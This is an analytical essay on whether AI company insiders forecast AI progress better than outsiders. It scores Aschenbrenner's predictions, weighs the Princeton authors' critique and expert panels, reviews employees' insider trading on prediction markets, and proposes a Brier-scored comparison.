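Insiders' lead over the public could grow even if the delay before each announcement stayed the same. If research went twice as fast, a six-week delay would hide as much progress as a twelve-week delay does at the old pace.

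*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports whether researchers expected companies to release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who clearly answered, half thought companies would keep these models internal, and 20% thought companies would release them. One participant expected companies to hold back their large models and sell smaller ones trained from them, because large models are expensive to serve and rivals could use their output to train imitations. In that case, customers would get new products regularly without seeing the best model.

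The interviewees also named pressures in the other direction. Companies need revenue, employees leak milestones, and AI developers like to boast. The mathematics model fits the last point, since OpenAI publicised its results but kept the model private. The split between the researchers is weak evidence about what companies will do because there were only 20 answers, but their reasons seem plausible.

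Anthropic's evidence from April 2026 suggests that the feedback was still modest. A fourfold rise in individual productivity does not make research four times as fast, because researchers also need computation to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast as without AI, and that doubling it through productivity alone would take a rise about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold. If the relationship is a simple power law, the exponent e must satisfy 40<sup>e</sup> = 2, which gives about 0.19. The fourfold rise would then speed up progress by

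4<sup>0.19</sup> ≈ 1.3 times

The estimate depends on Anthropic's private survey and its assumptions about research. It may already be out of date because Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew so much during 2026.

If the feedback does become strong, public release will be a late point to examine a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing before release with crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main risk is to the customer. A model used internally can cause harm or speed up research before it has any customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use affects which systems are released later and when, so outsiders could notice a change in the pace of releases without being able to see why.

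As an earlier warning, Charnock and colleagues propose tracking the share of a developer's internal inference that goes to its internal models. A rising share could show that the company was handing more research to those models. They acknowledge that publishing this figure might push rivals to speed up their own AI research, so they suggest publishing only a rough summary and giving the detailed numbers to regulators or third parties bound by confidentiality.

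## Do insiders forecast AI progress better than attentive outsiders?

Aschenbrenner attached numbers and years to many of his predictions in *Situational Awareness*, so anyone can now score them. Four of them were due in 2026:

| Quantity | Forecast of June 2024 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest training cluster | about 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.11 million at the largest site, Colossus 2 |
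| Its power | about 1 gigawatt | 0.95 gigawatts of IT power |
| Its cost | tens of billions of dollars | about $36 billion, at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt |
| AI revenue of one big technology company | $100 billion a year by about mid-2026 | $46 billion a year at Anthropic, based on its second quarter |

Aschenbrenner's cluster figures look very accurate, though they left a wide margin for error. He expected clusters to grow tenfold every two years, so any result between about 300,000 and 3 million H100-equivalents would have been proportionally closer to his figure for 2026 than to those for 2024 or 2028.

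He also forecast a training cluster, whereas several companies share Colossus 2 and probably use it partly for inference. The largest run with a disclosed chip count, for GPT-6 Astra, used about 100,000 GPUs. If they were GB200s, that is 253,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the forecast and slightly closer to his figure for 2024. He was right about what companies would build, but there is no public evidence that anyone has trained one model on a million H100-equivalents.

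### Did the hits need private facts?

Aschenbrenner started from GPT-4's cluster, which he put at about 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2022, and assumed growth of half an order of magnitude a year:

10,000 × 10<sup>0.5 × 4</sup> = 1,000,000

An outsider could have done the same calculation. The leaked figure for GPT-4, 25,000 A100s, is equivalent to about 8,000 H100s and was a year old by then. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of 3.2, somewhat less than the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI had already published.

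He also mentioned rumours of a cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in Kuwait. None of the five largest sites today is in Kuwait, so in this case the trend line was a better guide than the rumours.

His position may have given him the confidence to believe the trend line. According to *Retrospective Book Review*, which the newsletter AGI Friday published in autumn 2025, he noted that financial analysts kept thinking Nvidia's share price had nearly peaked. The analysts could see the same growth in spending as he could.

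Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was his forecast that a company such as Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion a year in revenue from AI products by mid-2026. (Nvidia passed $100 billion a year much earlier by selling chips.) Press reports had put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, so it had doubled in six months. At that rate, growing from $2 billion to $100 billion would take 5.6 doublings, or 34 months, until December 2026. Aschenbrenner got mid-2026 by rounding up along the way.

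The unrounded trend line did much better. It gives revenue of about $51 billion a year for June 2026, close to Anthropic's $46 billion. This comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic was picked afterwards, and the line started from OpenAI. But the same line gives about $15 billion for OpenAI's total revenue in 2025, and the leaked accounts show $13.07 billion.

His 2028 forecast of a cluster with 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 gigawatts of power is a harder test. The largest site that Epoch AI projects for that year, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2.3 gigawatts. To reach 10 million H100-equivalents there, Microsoft would need chips that provide 3.6 times as much computing per megawatt as those at Abilene. A developer could come closer to the forecast by linking several sites.

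### Predictions that are harder to score

*Retrospective Book Review* found that Aschenbrenner did not look "particularly wrong" on any prediction that relied on trend lines. That verdict has held up for clusters, but some of the review's evidence was weak. It repeated Wikipedia's claim that OpenAI was on track for 10 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2025, while OpenAI's own figure for that date was 1.9 gigawatts. The larger number probably described agreements to build data centres, not working ones.

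The review rated his claim that the lull after GPT-4 was temporary less favourably, because GPT-4.5 had been underwhelming. That judgement may be out of date, because Anthropic's index showed faster progress with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI returned to larger runs with Astra. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the improvement came from pre-training and how much from later stages.

Aschenbrenner expected both much more computation and "unhobbling", his term for methods such as reasoning and tool use that get more out of a model. A question in the review is whether he would be proved right if the predicted abilities came entirely from unhobbling. In that case, a forecaster should probably get credit for the date but not for the explanation.

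He predicted that "effective compute", which combines computation with gains in efficiency, would grow 100,000-fold between 2024 and 2027, about as much as it had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The reviewer tried to check the figure for past growth and got only 21,000-fold. Because their estimates of past growth differ by a factor of about five, they will have trouble agreeing on whether the forecast came true.

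Aschenbrenner also thought that growing secrecy would make it much harder for open models to compete. This prediction depended on how valuable the companies' secret methods were, which he should have been unusually well placed to judge as a former OpenAI researcher. Seven months after he made it, DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that scored close to OpenAI's o1.

### The case against deferring to insiders

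In December 2024 Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, three Princeton computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to industry leaders, whom they called "not significantly better informed than the rest of us". News reports had just revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having problems with their next models. Within about a month, people who had promised years of progress from larger models were saying that future progress would come from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

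The three authors accept that insiders know how unreleased models perform, but they think this puts insiders at most a few months ahead, because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their methods. They consider that lead minor in a three-year forecast.

A simple model supports them. Suppose the typical error of a forecast grows with the square root of the time it has to cover. If an insider forecasts H months ahead and the outsider's information is L months older, then

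outsider's error ÷ insider's error = √((H + L) ÷ H)

If insiders have a six-week lead, as they did with Mythos Preview, an outsider's error is 58% larger than an insider's for a forecast one month ahead, but only 2% larger for one three years ahead. Even with a seven-month lead, as with GPT-4, the outsider's error at three years is only 9% larger.

The argument is weaker for computing capacity, because Anthropic places orders far enough ahead that they already determine much of the first 12 to 18 months of a three-year forecast.

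Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor also say that insiders had long hinted at alarming private knowledge, but that whistleblowers relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else, except in what they revealed about OpenAI's safety processes. They don't think technical expertise gives insiders much of an advantage, because universities have just as much of it and extending a trend line requires little. Engineers may even forecast worse because they overlook business and social obstacles, as when the industry was too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade.

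Finally, industry leaders have a financial interest in what they predict. The paper's example is Ilya Sutskever, who promoted scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money for it. He later started a company with much less capital and said the age of scaling was over.

This is a good reason to discount public statements, but it doesn't show that insiders lack knowledge. The essay itself accepts reports that companies had trained larger models and not released them. If so, some employees knew about disappointing results while their leaders were still promising more progress from scaling. Sutskever may also have changed his mind because he learned something. The financial explanation is hard to test, because a financial motive could account for either opinion.

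An announcement by OpenAI soon showed that even a short lead can matter. The software developer Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, praised the essay on 19 December. The next day, OpenAI presented o3, a model that scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that scores on this test had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, so many people expected meaningful progress to take years. OpenAI's staff already knew before the announcement that it had come sooner.

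Still, the three outsiders had written that progress from longer computation was likely to be rapid in the short term. They got the direction right without private information, though they could not have known the size of the jump. They were also right that it was premature to declare larger models a dead end.

Their view of adoption looks less accurate so far. They thought it might take a decade or more to build products that take full advantage of even 2024's AI. This could still prove true, but Anthropic's revenue grew 46% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which suggests customers are finding uses quickly.

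### The record of company leaders

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He did not say whose code he meant. That October, he said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic. But the company's own figure for May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, was "over 80%" of the code it merged into its products and systems, still short of "essentially all".

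Anthropic also says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. An outsider who had expected it to reach 20% by May 2026 would have made a much larger error than Amodei, who predicted the change too early but correctly expected a very large one soon.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports two broader predictions. In late 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which was wrong on any ordinary reading. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that period has another year to run.

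Musk also announced a gigawatt at Colossus 2 about five months early. He probably knew better, since he could have asked the people running the site.

OpenAI did better with its October 2025 goal of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026. It said in September 2026 that it had succeeded. But OpenAI set the goal, worked towards it and judged the result, so this is weak evidence that it can forecast AI progress.

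These examples are a poor sample of what insiders believe. Chief executives are speaking to customers, investors and possible recruits, and the engineers who monitor training runs usually say nothing in public.

### Panels that were too slow, and AI 2027

Independent forecasters, by contrast, have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two difficult benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. In a follow-up contest for 2023, the forecasts were again too low, and experts' forecasts were even lower, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

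In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, said 2.3%, and AI experts said 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were somewhat closer, but both groups had considered this outcome very unlikely.

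The institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts. In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, instead overestimated how fast AI would progress that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. They expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best score that summer was about 75%. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as they had forecast.

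That error is fairly small for such an ambitious scenario. But Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a year earlier, and his co-authors included Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had not worked there. The scenario therefore provides little evidence of how useful private facts are.

### Comparing staff with outsiders

No published study appears to have scored employees with access to unreleased models against outsiders on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest. In its first surveys, the institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. However, the industry group includes many people who have never seen an unreleased model, and similar forecasts can still turn out to differ in accuracy.

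Interviews suggest a sharper divide over AI that could automate AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, every participant from a frontier company reported regular internal discussions of the idea, which management encouraged. Academics described a sceptical environment, and one said that people who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These opinions concern a future event, so nobody can judge their accuracy yet.

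The interviews show that both insiders and outsiders face social pressure. A company employee may find it awkward to predict a plateau, while an academic may worry about funding after predicting rapid progress.

### Employees who bet

Prediction markets provide more direct evidence that private information helps people forecast narrow questions. On Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who buys a share for 20 cents makes 80 cents if the event happens.

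OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not describe the trades. The analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events across 60 accounts. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) adds that 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its browser.

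In another case, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, as The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports.

Suspicious accounts are weaker evidence than a dismissal, because investigators find them by looking for winners. If 10,000 people each guess four release dates, with a 20% chance of getting each one right, about 16 will get all four right by luck. New accounts that place large bets just before an announcement are harder to explain as luck.

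US prosecutors have criminally charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Google-related markets in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The bets concerned Google's list of the year's most searched people, not AI. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar and switched to the singer D4vd when internal data changed. Google said all employees could use the tool that showed the data.

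The insider trading charges against the Google engineer are allegations. His lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Dubach writes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. Dubach relies on other people's reporting, and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention such a bet.

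Insiders' bets can also inform outsiders, because when employees buy shares that pay out if a release comes early, the price rises publicly. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting this kind of trading, lists several OpenAI launches among the documented cases. It notes that commercial trackers show which accounts have done well but don't turn this into a signal about the future. An outsider who sees a price jump therefore still has to guess whether the buyer has inside information.

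### Which questions favour insiders

Insiders should do best on the kind of question the markets cover. The company decides the release date, and the outcome is known within days or weeks. Insiders have a similar advantage on test scores once a checkpoint exists, because an employee who has seen a model score 76% only has to forecast whether the company will publish that score.

An employee of one AI company has little more than gossip about a rival's next release. For forecasts several years ahead, growth trends and the supply of chips and electricity matter more than any one model's results.

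Private information is even less useful for forecasting economic effects, because these also depend on customers, competitors and regulators. Companies can misjudge demand even for their own products. Anthropic's shortage of computing power for customers suggests that it underestimated demand when ordering capacity a year or so earlier.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive may be the hardest to improve with inside information. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a persistent tendency for experts to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they make the forecast. A 2023 survey gave a median of 2047, and in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050. Both dates were 24 years ahead, though the institute's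 experts used a demanding definition and assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100.

Company leaders tend to name much earlier dates for AGI than outsiders do. They have seen newer models, but nobody knows what steps remain or how many there are. An unreleased model with better scores is useful evidence only if the forecaster knows how scores relate to the ability to do a whole job.

### Why the record can mislead

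People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. If progress then turns out to be rapid, employees will look better informed than outsiders even if they learned nothing at work, and if it turns out to be slow, they will look worse informed.

Fame is another source of selection bias. Many people have left OpenAI and made predictions, but Aschenbrenner's are widely discussed partly because some came true. A fair count would also have to include the forgotten forecasts.

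Hindsight affects how people judge a forecast most when the forecast is loosely worded. Aschenbrenner wrote that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. *Retrospective Book Review* says this is clearly true of homework and exams but acknowledges that he meant more than that. Readers who already admire him can count the forecast as correct, while sceptics can point to all the jobs that graduates still do.

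### A fair test

A better test would use several hundred precise questions about release dates, scores, cluster sizes, revenue and employment. Employees with access to unreleased models and outsiders with similar expertise would answer on the same day, with the same amount of time. The organisers would compare both groups' answers with a simple trend line, since it did so well on Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

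Everyone would give probabilities, which the organisers could grade with the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an insider gives a release a 90% chance and an outsider gives it 60%. If the release happens, the insider scores 0.01 and the outsider scores 0.16. If it doesn't, the insider scores 0.81 and the outsider scores 0.36, so confidence helps only if the forecaster is right often enough.

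Comparing the two groups takes many questions, because luck can easily decide the result of a small sample. Suppose insiders' scores are better by 0.03 on average, and the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. About 180 independent questions, or (2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03)², would be required for the average difference to be twice its standard error. One surprising model can decide many questions at once, so the number required in practice would be higher.

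Employees should also answer questions about their competitors. If their advantage comes from private facts, it should be large for their own company's models and mostly disappear for a rival's, but it should be about the same for both if it comes from taking trends seriously.

Polymarket now forbids trading on confidential information, so an open market with real money would exclude the most interesting participants, the insiders who have such information. An independent organiser could instead seal the answers until the events are over, publish only group averages, and pay for accuracy without telling employers how their staff answered. Some answers would still be sensitive, and companies might refuse to take part.

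The new arrangements for outside evaluators allow a smaller version of the same test. METR's researchers at Anthropic, or Apollo Research's at OpenAI, could write down forecasts before they get access and answer the same questions again a month later. A comparison group without access would also answer twice, to account for news that became public in the meantime. Because the same people would forecast with and without private information, differences in who chooses to work at an AI company would matter much less.
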